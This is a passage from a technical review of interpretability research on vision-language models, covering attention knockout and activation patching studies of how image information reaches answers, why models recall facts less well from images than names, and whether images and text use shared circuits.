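Neo and colleagues found evidence for the direct route in LLaVA-1.5. They wrote 100 questions about objects in photographs, such as "What is on the bed?", started the model's reply with "It is a" and checked whether the next word was still correct when they blocked attention between certain tokens. When they stopped the final token from attending to the object's visual tokens and their immediate neighbours in all layers, accuracy fell to 67% of its original level. Blocking this attention only in the first ten layers had no effect, while blocking it only in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82%.

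They also tested a suggestion by Basu and colleagues (2024) that LLaVA gathers information about the image in the last row of visual tokens before using it. Cutting this row off from the rest of the image did not lower accuracy.

Two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct under the main knockout, so the final token must often have had another source of information. The query tokens are an obvious candidate, as are the words "It is", which come after the image and could still attend to it. The experiment blocked neither link, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

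Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, concluded that the text-mediated route dominates. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs. They blocked links in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

change = (p_after − p_before) / p_before

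In LLaVA-1.5 13B, cutting the links from the question tokens to the final token lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 30% for questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The effect was strongest in the middle of the model's 40 layers. Cutting the links from the visual tokens to the final token made almost no difference for most question types.

Cutting the links from the visual tokens to the query tokens had the largest effect. Doing this in the first few layers lowered the probability by about 60% on average, and doing it around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% on average for four of the six question types. Most of the early drop came from cutting off patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, while most of the later drop came from cutting off patches containing those objects. Zhang and colleagues infer that the query tokens first receive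 general information about the scene and then details about the relevant objects. The early drop may partly reflect the number of patches cut off, since the rest of the image is usually larger than the objects, but this would not explain why the object patches matter more around layer 10.

The answer became readable at the final token soon after this second transfer. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave the lower-case form of the correct word a probability of 20 to 70%, depending on the question type. In later layers, the capitalised version replaced it.

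Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied longer descriptions, mainly in InternVL2-76B. They blocked attention from the generated words to the image, so visual information could reach those words only through the query tokens. The model still described the image. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the query tokens store a summary of the whole image, and that the model takes finer details directly from the visual tokens in the middle layers.

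All these studies used attention knockout, so a small effect from blocking one route may only mean that the same information was also available by the other route.

### Giving the two routes conflicting information

Salazar and colleagues addressed this by patching activations between two images with different correct answers. They studied three tasks:

- Recognition: "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
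- Spatial relations: "Where is the circle in relation to the square?"
- Localisation: "Where is the circle in the image?"

For each task, they drew 400 images of coloured shapes on a white background. The images came in pairs that differed only in the property the question asked about. For recognition, a circle might become a star of the same colour in the same place. They also used photographs. For relations and localisation, they mirrored each photograph to swap left and right. For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects that shared the same question, such as "What is the person holding?" They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly for both images.

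In the main experiment, the model processed one image of the pair while Salazar and colleagues replaced its query tokens, in every layer, with those from the run on the other image. The visual tokens then supported one answer and the query tokens the other. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows visual tokens | Answer follows query tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
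| Recognition | Shapes | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | Shapes | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | Shapes | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Recognition thus used the direct route, and spatial relations used the text-mediated one. Localisation used the direct route for shapes and the text-mediated route for photographs.

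Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers the information moved. For spatial relations, replacing the visual tokens changed the answer when done in the early layers, but not after the middle of the network. In the middle layers, replacing the query tokens changed the answer instead, and in later layers only replacing the final token did. For recognition, replacing the query tokens had no effect in any layer.

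Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model can look up a simple attribute directly, but compares objects and combines information mostly at the text tokens. This could also explain the difference in localisation. A photograph often contains several objects, so the model has to find the right one before it can say where it is. A single shape on a white background requires no such search. But the photographs differ from the drawings in many other ways, and LLaVA-1.5 7B showed text-mediated localisation even for single shapes. Adding distracting shapes to the drawings one at a time would test this explanation better.

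The other results were fairly consistent across models. InternVL3.5-4B had the same pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B, although patching the query tokens had a somewhat weaker effect. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recognition always followed the visual tokens, while spatial relations in photographs followed the query tokens about 99% of the time. Relations between shapes followed the query tokens 79.5% of the time in the 8B model and 100% in the 32B model. LLaVA-1.5 is less informative about these relations because it answered only 28.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without the image.

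### How the prompt changes the route

For recognition, the route also depended on whether the prompt listed the possible answers. When the prompt asked for a single-word answer without listing the options, replacing the query tokens never changed the model's answer about a shape. When the prompt listed "circle", "square", "star" and "triangle" as the permitted answers, replacing the query tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer. Qwen3-VL-4B answered all the shape questions correctly with both prompts, so difficulty cannot explain the difference.

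The listed words may give the model a place to record which option matches the image. Salazar and colleagues did not test this, but they ruled out sensitivity to wording in general, since rephrasing the questions did not change the dominant route in any task. Listing the answers also left it unchanged for spatial relations and localisation.

This helps to reconcile the earlier studies, which may each have identified the usual route for their own questions. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list two possible answers, and two others ask the model to compare objects or to check whether either of two objects is present. The remaining type includes questions about where something is, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?", and localisation in photographs mostly took the text-mediated route. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object without giving it options,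 which none of the six types does.

A result from a multiple-choice benchmark may not apply when a user asks the same question without listing answers. The model may be equally accurate in both cases but reach the answer in a different way.

### What happens without the usual route

Salazar and colleagues then tested whether the model could use the other route if necessary. In one experiment, they replaced the image with random noise but inserted the query tokens from a run with the original image. In others, they used attention knockout in all layers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with the knockout columns showing changes in accuracy in percentage points:

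| Task | Images | Accuracy with noise image and original query tokens | Visual to final cut | Visual to query cut | Query to final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
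| Localisation | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Photographs | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The query tokens contained enough information to identify the object in most photographs, but they had almost no influence on recognition when the visual tokens supported a different answer. The model could also still recognise objects when the final token could not attend to any visual token. Patching between images suggests that recognition uses the direct route, but this knockout alone could suggest that it does not. Salazar and colleagues therefore argue that an ablation can show what a model could do rather than what it normally does.

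Researchers had found backup components in text-only language models, but these usually made up for only part of the loss. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the substitute route worked almost as well as the original. LLaVA-1.5 did worse in Neo and colleagues' experiment, where it lost a third of its accuracy when only the object's tokens and their neighbours were inaccessible. Salazar and colleagues used questions from the same source for their photographs, but they counted an answer as correct if it ranked first among a fixed list of candidates. This scoring is more lenient, so the difference between the models may be smaller than it looks.

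The results that Salazar and colleagues describe as rerouting may not require the model to switch routes. In an invented example with two possible answers, the visual tokens normally add 12 to the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one, and the query tokens add 6. If patching makes the query tokens favour the wrong answer by 6, the right answer still leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8%. If a knockout instead removes the visual tokens' contribution, the query tokens' 6 remains and the probability is again 99.8%. The patch would appear to have no effect and the knockout would appear to activate a substitute, even though the query tokens supply a third of the right answer's logit advantage in every ordinary run.

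Patching between images shows which source prevails when the two disagree. It is better evidence than a knockout of what the model ordinarily uses, but it does not prove that the weaker source contributes nothing. Measuring logit differences instead of probabilities would help show whether the model switches routes or always draws on both.

The results for LLaVA-1.5 are also hard to explain. Patching indicated that the model recognises shapes through the direct route, but cutting that route lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 points, while cutting the links from the visual tokens to the query tokens lowered it by 75.5 points, to its level without an image. If the query tokens play no part in recognition, it is unclear why they need access to the image.

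This may be because patching between two images can only detect information that differs between them. LLaVA's query tokens may also need information from the image that is the same for a circle and a star, such as the presence of a single object on a plain background. Without it, they may no longer guide the final token to the right place. The knockout could also have put the query tokens in a state that never normally occurs and that disrupts later processing. In either case, "direct" would describe where LLaVA gets the shape's identity, but not everything it needs to answer.

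The small effect of cutting the links from the query tokens to the final token is also hard to interpret. For spatial relations, patching shows that the query tokens determine the answer, yet cutting these links lowered accuracy on photographs by only 1.5 points. The model may have used the direct route instead. Special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a user's message, could also have carried the information to the final token, because Salazar and colleagues did not block them.

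These experiments cover short answers to questions that can be answered from the image alone. Questions that also require stored knowledge involve further steps. The experiments show that low attention from the final token to the image is weak evidence that a model has ignored the image. Increasing that attention affects only the direct route, so it may not help much with questions about spatial relations.

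### Models that pass image information through one token

In some models, image information reaches the answer mainly through a special token. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, two native multimodal models that can generate both images and text. Neither builds on an existing language model or a vision encoder such as CLIP. The published versions of Emu3 specialised in either generating or understanding images, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned one to do both.

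They compared these with four models built on existing language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images. All six models have an end-of-image token, which marks where the image stops and the text begins.

In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40 to 50% of the text tokens' attention to the image part of the input in layers 2 to 6. Attention alone does not show that a token carries useful information, so Serra and colleagues also compared the end-of-image token's vectors for different animal photographs. After the first few layers, more than 40% of a vector's 30 nearest neighbours came from photographs of the same kind of animal. The last visual token received even more attention in the later layers, but almost none of its neighbours came from photographs of the same kind of animal.

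For the knockouts, they stopped the text tokens from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the visual tokens before it. They used 2,000 examples from each dataset. VQAv2 consists of questions about photographs, and the caption scores are for COCO images:

| Model | Task | No knockout | End-of-image token blocked | All visual tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
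| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | Questions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Pixtral | Captions | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | Questions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Janus | Captions | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
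| VILA-U | Questions | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| VILA-U | Captions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Serra and colleagues call the end-of-image token in native models such as Chameleon a "narrow gate". Blocking it almost destroyed Chameleon's ability to write captions, but hardly affected the four models built on existing language models. Those four failed at captioning when their text tokens could not attend to the visual tokens.

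The name fits Chameleon better than Emu3. On question answering, blocking the visual tokens hurt Emu3's performance more than blocking the end-of-image token did. Even in Chameleon-7B, some information bypasses the end-of-image token, since blocking the visual tokens lowered the caption score from 0.48 to 0.27.

Patching supports the knockout results. Serra and colleagues gave the models a photograph of one animal followed by "This animal is a", then replaced the end-of-image token's vector with one from a photograph of another animal. The second animal became more likely than the first in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and about 75% in Emu3. LLaVA-OneVision's answers did not change. The visual tokens still came from the first photograph, so the changed answers are good evidence that Chameleon and Emu3 rely on the end-of-image token in ordinary runs.

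Like the visual tokens, the end-of-image token cannot contain information from a question that follows it, so it has to summarise the image in advance. This could make it a poor source of small details that matter only for certain questions, although Serra and colleagues did not test different kinds of detail separately. They warn that changing this one token could be enough to manipulate the model's answer.

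Fine-tuning can make these models less dependent on the gate. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing the text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token. Afterwards, the models did almost as well without access to that token as with it, and their normal performance stayed about the same. Models given ordinary fine-tuning still depended on the token.

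Serra and colleagues suggest three causes of the gate: training from scratch on both modalities, learning to generate images as well as text, and using an image encoder that represents local visual features rather than concepts. Generating images is not sufficient by itself, because Janus and VILA-U do so without developing such a gate. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three characteristics, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the other two. It also doesn't establish whether native models with other kinds of image encoder develop such a gate.

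## Where facts are stored and why images recall them less well

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the Space Needle and asks, "Which city is this building located in?" To answer "Seattle", a model has to recognise the building and then recall where it stands. The second step relies on knowledge stored in the language model's weights. If the user instead writes "Which city is the Space Needle in?", the model already has the name and only has to recall the city.

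A model that names the wrong city for a photograph of the Space Needle may not have recognised the building, or may not know where it is. It may also recognise the building and know its city but fail to connect the two. To isolate this last failure, researchers ask the model to name what each image shows and discard the images it cannot name.

### Recall from names and from images

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (EMNLP 2025). The questions covered everyday objects, foods, landmarks and sums with handwritten digits. One version of each question named the entity and came with an uninformative image, such as random pixels. The other showed the entity and referred to it only as the thing in the image. On average, the models answered 84.70% of questions correctly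 from names and 42.05% from images. When only exact matches with the expected answer counted, the figures were 52.87% and 23.85%.

The choice of questions makes the gap look larger. The test included only questions for which the model could identify the entity and could answer correctly when given both the name and the image, which favours the version with names. It also excluded questions that the model could answer without seeing the entity, which would have raised the score for images. The halving is therefore specific to this selection. The gap was widest for sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", where accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28%. These require arithmetic, so the difficulty extends beyond recalling facts to other uses of what the model has recognised.

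Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, filtered only for recognition. Their dataset, PopVQA, contains celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, and they tested each model on the entities it could name:

| Model | Entities recognised | Correct from name | Correct from image |
|---|---|---|---|
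| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

When the question asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a photograph, a common mistake was to name the person in the photograph instead. In those cases the model had identified the person but had not used that identity to recall the requested fact.

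Newer models still score lower on image questions than on text questions. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports drops of about 8 to 28 points, with the largest for GPT-5.2. Some of each drop may come from failing to recognise the item in the image rather than failing to recall facts about it.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

Work on text-only models suggests that factual recall begins in the early layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the words naming the subject and then restores activations one place at a time. Restoring early layers at the subject's last token had a large effect, much of it from the MLPs. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found neurons tied to particular entities, mostly in layers 0 to 5. Suppressing an entity's neurons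 made the model unable to recall facts about that entity.

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of this process for questions about images. They studied LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2, a small language model. Their dataset, VQA-Constraints, marks the words in each question that refer to the image, such as "this building". They report that it has 9,700 questions, but the parts they list add up to about 7,700.

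They adapt causal tracing by corrupting the question. When they replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", the question no longer depends on the photograph, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. They then copy activations from the normal run into this corrupted run, from one layer or a window of adjacent layers at a time. The indirect effect measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

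indirect effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.6 after the restoration, the indirect effect is 0.5.

The MLPs with high indirect effects were in layers 1 to 4 in LLaVA-7B and layers 4 to 7 in Vicuna-7B, its text-only counterpart. Basu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models do.

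These ranges are only partly comparable because restoring a single layer was enough to produce an effect in LLaVA, but in Vicuna the researchers had to restore five adjacent layers at once. Restoring a wide window of layers locates the effect less precisely and can add up many small effects. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example from text models. With windows of ten layers, recall seemed to have a second site in layers 18 to 25, but no single MLP layer there had an effect above about 0.03.

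Basu and colleagues also measured how much each visual token contributed, through attention, to the words "this building". The largest contributions came from roughly the last 36 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens, in the first attention layer. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried information from those words to the final token. Basu and colleagues suggest that the late visual tokens summarise the image, but they did not test this by intervening on the tokens, and Neo and colleagues later found evidence against it when they knocked out the last row of visual tokens.

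### What replacing the words can show

LLaVA's visual tokens do not depend on the question, so they are identical in the normal and corrupted runs, and copying them from one run to the other changes nothing. The experiment therefore cannot show at which layer the visual tokens come to represent the Space Needle.

Replacing the words could also produce an early-layer effect by itself. If the first few MLPs turn "Taj Mahal" into information about a monument in Agra, restoring their normal outputs removes much of that information, and the photograph can determine the answer again. "Seattle" would then become more likely even if the model recalled the city much later, for example in layer 20.

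This may not be the full explanation, because Basu and colleagues report that the same method identified later layers in Vicuna. But a text question already names the subject, so the corruption in Vicuna replaces one name with another, while in LLaVA it replaces a general phrase with a name. That difference could produce different results even if both models store facts in the same layers.

Corrupting the image would be a more direct test. Basu and colleagues added noise to the visual tokens and to the phrase "this building", but restoring activations then had no clear effect in any layer, even when they restored ten layers at a time. They attribute this to the large amount of noise, which affected hundreds of tokens. This explanation is plausible, so the failed test is weak evidence against early storage, but the early-layer result still depends on the replaced words. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*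 (2024) avoids noise by using pairs of images that differ in one property.

### Editing the weights

Basu and colleagues then used the early layers to change what LLaVA answers. Their method, MultEdit, edits one matrix W in an MLP. For a given photograph and question, k is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of "this building". They search for an output vector z that makes the right answer likely, then choose the new W to minimise

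‖Wk − z‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. The first term makes W produce z when it receives k, and the second keeps the change small. The solution is

W = (λW₀ + zkᵀ)(λI + kkᵀ)⁻¹

They set λ to 0.01. If k has length one, the edited matrix maps k to a mix of about 99% z and 1% the old output. An input at right angles to k produces the same output as before, so an edit can have little effect on answers to unrelated questions.

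On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly, the edits raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82. The probability was 0.76 when the questions were reworded. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. For facts about rare landmarks, the probability after editing was 0.83, or 0.79 with rewording, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%.

These are good results for an editing method, but they are weak evidence of where the model had stored the facts. The edit can work in any layer where some output z leads to the right answer, even if that layer played no part in recall before the edit. Editing layer 2 gave the best results, but editing middle and later layers also had a considerable effect.

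*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) found that edits made with an image and text together can fail when the question uses text alone. For example, an edited model might give the correct location for the building in the photograph but the old answer when the user types the building's name. The paper also found that LLaVA's most important neurons were mainly in deep layers, whether the question used an image, text or both. This conflicts with the early-layer account, though the two studies measured importance differently.

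### Recognition that comes too late

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, propose a reason why vision-language models recall facts less well from images than from names. In a text-only model, the name "Space Needle" is present from the first layer, so the early MLPs can retrieve facts about it. A vision-language model given a photograph may need many layers to form a representation of the Space Needle, and by then the information has passed the early MLPs that would have retrieved those facts.

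They tested 14 vision-language models on 1,000 factual questions each, using an image version and a text version of every question. They kept only images whose main entity the vision-language model could name. Each model's text-only original answered the text versions, except that native multimodal models have no such original and answered both versions themselves. Accuracy was lower with images in 11 of the 14. The table shows eight of them, with results for ordinary prompts and for prompts that asked the model to reason in a few sentences before answering. With images, the reasoning prompt also told the model to describe the image and identify the entity.

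| Model | Name | Image | Name, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

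With 1,000 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about three points, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The large gaps in the LLaVA models could partly reflect facts that the language model lost during multimodal training. This loss cannot explain all of the gaps, because Cohen and colleagues also found large gaps between the same LLaVA model's answers from names and its answers from images.

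To see which layers each model used, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name in the text-only models and to the visual tokens in the vision-language models. They then used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much restoring each component would affect the output. The text-only models relied on early layers at the name and on middle-to-late layers at the final token. The three LLaVA models tested relied only on the later group. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had small gaps or none, used both groups.

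Venhoff and colleagues got a matching result with probes. At each layer, they trained a probe on the average of the question's tokens to tell which of 50 kinds of object the image showed. Accuracy was poor until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models but high at every layer in Gemma and Qwen.

As a causal test, the researchers took early MLP outputs from a text-only model reading the entity's name and inserted them into LLaVA's early layers, using questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and LLaVA had not. This corrected 35% of LLaVA's answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. Some of this advantage must come from how they chose the positions, because they estimated where the insertion would push LLaVA towards the text-only model's correct answer. The inserted outputs also came from a run that contained the name, so they may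 have supplied the identity or even the fact itself. The result shows that LLaVA can use such information in its early layers, but not that late recognition caused the original errors.

### Does lateness cause the gap?

The probes show when the entity's identity reaches the question's tokens, but the visual tokens may contain it earlier. Cohen and colleagues tested this by freezing the visual tokens in their initial state up to layer 20. LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP could still name almost half of the entities it had recognised before, and the CLIP version could name more than 30%. The connector's output therefore already contained enough information to identify these entities.

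Another experiment replaced one entity's visual tokens with another's. When the replacement was made at any layer up to 14, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the inserted entity. The original entity became the more frequent answer only from about layer 20 of 32. The visual tokens therefore determine the answer until quite late, even if they contained the identity much earlier. The problem may lie in passing the identity to the question's tokens, as well as in recognising the entity.

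Identifying an entity early may help slightly, but most of the gap between images and names remains. In LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, Cohen and colleagues found that for entities identifiable in the first five layers, accuracy fell by 18.2 points when images replaced names, compared with 15.4 points for the others. If lateness were the main cause, the early group should have shown the smaller drop. But that group was also better known, with 44.2% correct from names against 34.7%, so its accuracy had further to fall. As a share of accuracy from names, the early group kept 59% and the late group 55%. With SigLIP, the shares were 56% and 50%.

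Another test copies the visual tokens' later states back into earlier layers, so that the image information passes through those layers again. Venhoff and colleagues found that this corrected only 13% of the answers. It should have corrected more if the only problem were that the entity is identified too late, but its identity may not have been fully formed in the copied states. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these came from layers 6 to 16, before the visual tokens stop determining the entity. In the 13B model, the states were copied into layers 13 to 23, too late to reach the early MLPs.

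### Writing the name first

A model that writes "This is the Space Needle" before answering has turned the photograph into text, and its early layers can then process the name. This fits the large gains of the Pixtral models in the table above. LLaVA-1.5-13B also improved, by nine points. But the LLaVA-MORE gap stayed at 18 points because its text-only original improved just as much, and LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse with images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points although its probes showed no delay, so reasoning prompts must help in other ways too, perhaps by making the model recall background facts before answering.

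Training can also reduce the gap. Venhoff and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-VL's strong results to its multimodal training on more than four trillion tokens. Ashok and colleagues propose training the connector on factual questions as well as captions, which would take less compute, but they have not tested the idea.

In recent models that reason at length before answering, most errors seem to come from misidentifying the entity in the image. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions about entities in images. On average, for 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified the entity in its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the image with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, so they knew most of the facts but had looked them up for the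 wrong entity.

Min and colleagues then interrupted reasoning that had led to a wrong identification and inserted a distinctive visual detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter. This raised recognition by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points when they inserted a general description of the image. Part of the difference comes from how they selected the details, since they used only those from which another model could name the entity without seeing the image. Training two Qwen3.5 models to mention such details raised their accuracy on knowledge questions by 2.0 and 1.6 points.

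### An experiment to decide between the accounts

The early-storage and late-recognition accounts can both be true if they describe different things. Early MLPs may retrieve facts when a name is available and help determine what "this building" refers to, while the identity of a building in a photograph reaches those words only later. This is plausible because *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that, in text models, information about an entity is available at its name from the earliest layers but controls the answer only much later, once it reaches the final token.

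The stronger claim, that layers 1 to 4 retrieve "Seattle" from a photograph, is hard to reconcile with the later studies. The building's identity would need to reach the question's tokens in LLaVA by those layers, and probing showed little sign of it there. The idea that LLaVA recognises the building late is better supported, but late recognition probably explains only part of the gap in recall between images and text.

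A better experiment would keep the question fixed and change the photograph. One run would show the Space Needle in Seattle and the other the CN Tower in Toronto. The model would need to recognise both and know where they are. Researchers would copy MLP outputs at "this building" from the Toronto run into the Seattle run, one layer at a time, and measure the logit of "Toronto" minus that of "Seattle". If layers 1 to 4 retrieve the fact, copying their outputs should move the answer towards Toronto. If the building's identity reaches those tokens later, only later layers should have this effect.

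Testing whether lateness causes errors requires a second step, using questions that the model answers correctly from the name but not from the photograph. Researchers could take the early-layer activations for the words "Space Needle" and insert them at "this building", either in the same early layers or in later ones. If lateness causes the errors, the early insertion should correct more answers than the late one. As a control, researchers could insert activations for another landmark's name, which should change the answer to that landmark's city.

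## Whether images and text are processed by the same circuits

A model that recalls facts less well from photographs than from names may be using different components for the two. A model might also use different attention heads and MLP neurons to count the bananas in a picture than to count them in a typed list of the same objects. If so, improving its counting in text may not improve its counting in images.

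Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts objects in images, using pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of black dots. Up to about layer 15, copying the visual tokens' activations from one run into the other changed the model's count. In later layers, copying the last prompt token's activations changed it instead, most strongly at layer 23. Of the model's 784 attention heads, 43 had a clear effect on the answer. The experiments did not include lists of words, so they cannot show whether the model uses the same heads to count items in text.

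### The same task as an image and as text

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the two formats directly on five tasks. A sum such as "56 + 14" appears either as typed text or as a picture of the sum. For ordering, the model sees a row of coloured objects or reads a description of it, then names the colour of, say, the third object from the left. Factual recall uses a name or a photograph, and sentiment uses a description of a scene or a generated image of it. The table gives accuracy to the nearest per cent, with text first and images second:

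| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 79 / 71 | 49 / 66 | 89 / 73 |
| Arithmetic | 99 / 68 | 26 / 23 | 99 / 88 |
| Ordering | 87 / 74 | 77 / 81 | 76 / 46 |
| Factual recall | 74 / 68 | 83 / 45 | 81 / 67 |
| Sentiment | 97 / 93 | 98 / 70 | 99 / 93 |

The averages are 81% for text and 68% for images, although Pixtral did better with images on counting and ordering.

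For each model, task and format, Nikankin and colleagues looked for a circuit made of attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt. They paired every prompt with another that had a different answer and used attribution patching to estimate how much each component affects the choice between the two answers. They then kept only the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of all others with those from the second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

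faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none)

where LD is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. LD_full comes from the intact model, and LD_none from a run in which every component has its activation replaced. If the intact model has a difference of 5, the fully replaced one −5 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. Nikankin and colleagues took the smallest circuit that scored above 80% on prompts they had not used to find it. On average, this required 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

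They then divided each circuit into three parts by position. The data part covers the image or the typed list, the query part covers the question, and the generation part covers the final token.

### How many components the circuits share

The overlap between two circuits is the number of components in both, divided by the number in at least one. Nikankin and colleagues corrected it for the overlap expected between random circuits of the same sizes:

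corrected overlap = (overlap − chance) / (1 − chance)

Average overlap between the image and text circuits was close to zero in the parts that handle the data, 12% in those that handle the query and 38% in those that handle generation. The overall average was 18%, and the paper describes the circuits as largely disjoint. They were also largely disjoint in Gemma-3, whose language model had images in its training data from the start, so separate circuits are not simply left over from training on text alone.

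The fraction of components that two parts share can be higher than these percentages. If each part has 100 components and chance overlap is negligible, 12% means that they share about 21 components, and 38% means about 55, so more than half of the components at the final token could be the same. Differences in size also limit the overlap. A circuit with 7 components that lies entirely inside one with 15 has an overlap of only 47%.

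It is also unclear how much overlap to expect if the model did use the same circuit for both formats. The natural comparison would be the overlap between circuits found from two separate sets of text prompts for the same task, which Nikankin and colleagues do not report. That overlap could be well below 100%. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), two methods of scoring components in text-only models produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by 23% for heads and whole MLPs, and 16% for neurons. Nikankin and colleagues used one method throughout and averaged its scores over many prompts, so their circuits should be more repeatable than this. Noise alone does not easily explain the near-zero overlap in the data parts, but it could partly explain the 12% overlap in the query parts.

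Circuits can also share components that aren't specific to either task. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 56% between the circuits for different tasks when they used heads and whole MLPs as components. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. Some of the components that Nikankin and colleagues found in both formats may therefore be needed for any one-word answer, rather than for counting in particular. Measuring the overlap between the circuits for counting in text and arithmetic in images would give a baseline. For image tasks, Che and colleagues found an overlap of more than a third between the 20 most important heads for counting and those for tasks that involve reasoning, which corresponds to at least ten shared heads. The heads for naming colours overlapped little with those for the other tasks.

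### Using different components for the same function

Two different sets of components can do the same job. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues ran text prompts with the text circuit but replaced its query part with the image circuit's. They also did the reverse, averaged the two faithfulness scores, and repeated the test for the data and generation parts. The swap changes which components stay active, without moving activations from an image run into a text run.

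Swapping the query or generation parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts lowered it to the level of randomly chosen components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model handles the question and produces the answer in functionally the same way for both formats, though mostly with different components, and that only the processing of the image or list itself differs in function.

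The conclusion about function is plausible, but the swaps might have succeeded because of the few shared components. Overlap counts every component equally, whereas faithfulness depends on how much each one contributes. If the 12% overlap in the query parts includes the most influential components, a swap would work even if the other components did different things. Repeating the swaps without the shared components would test this.

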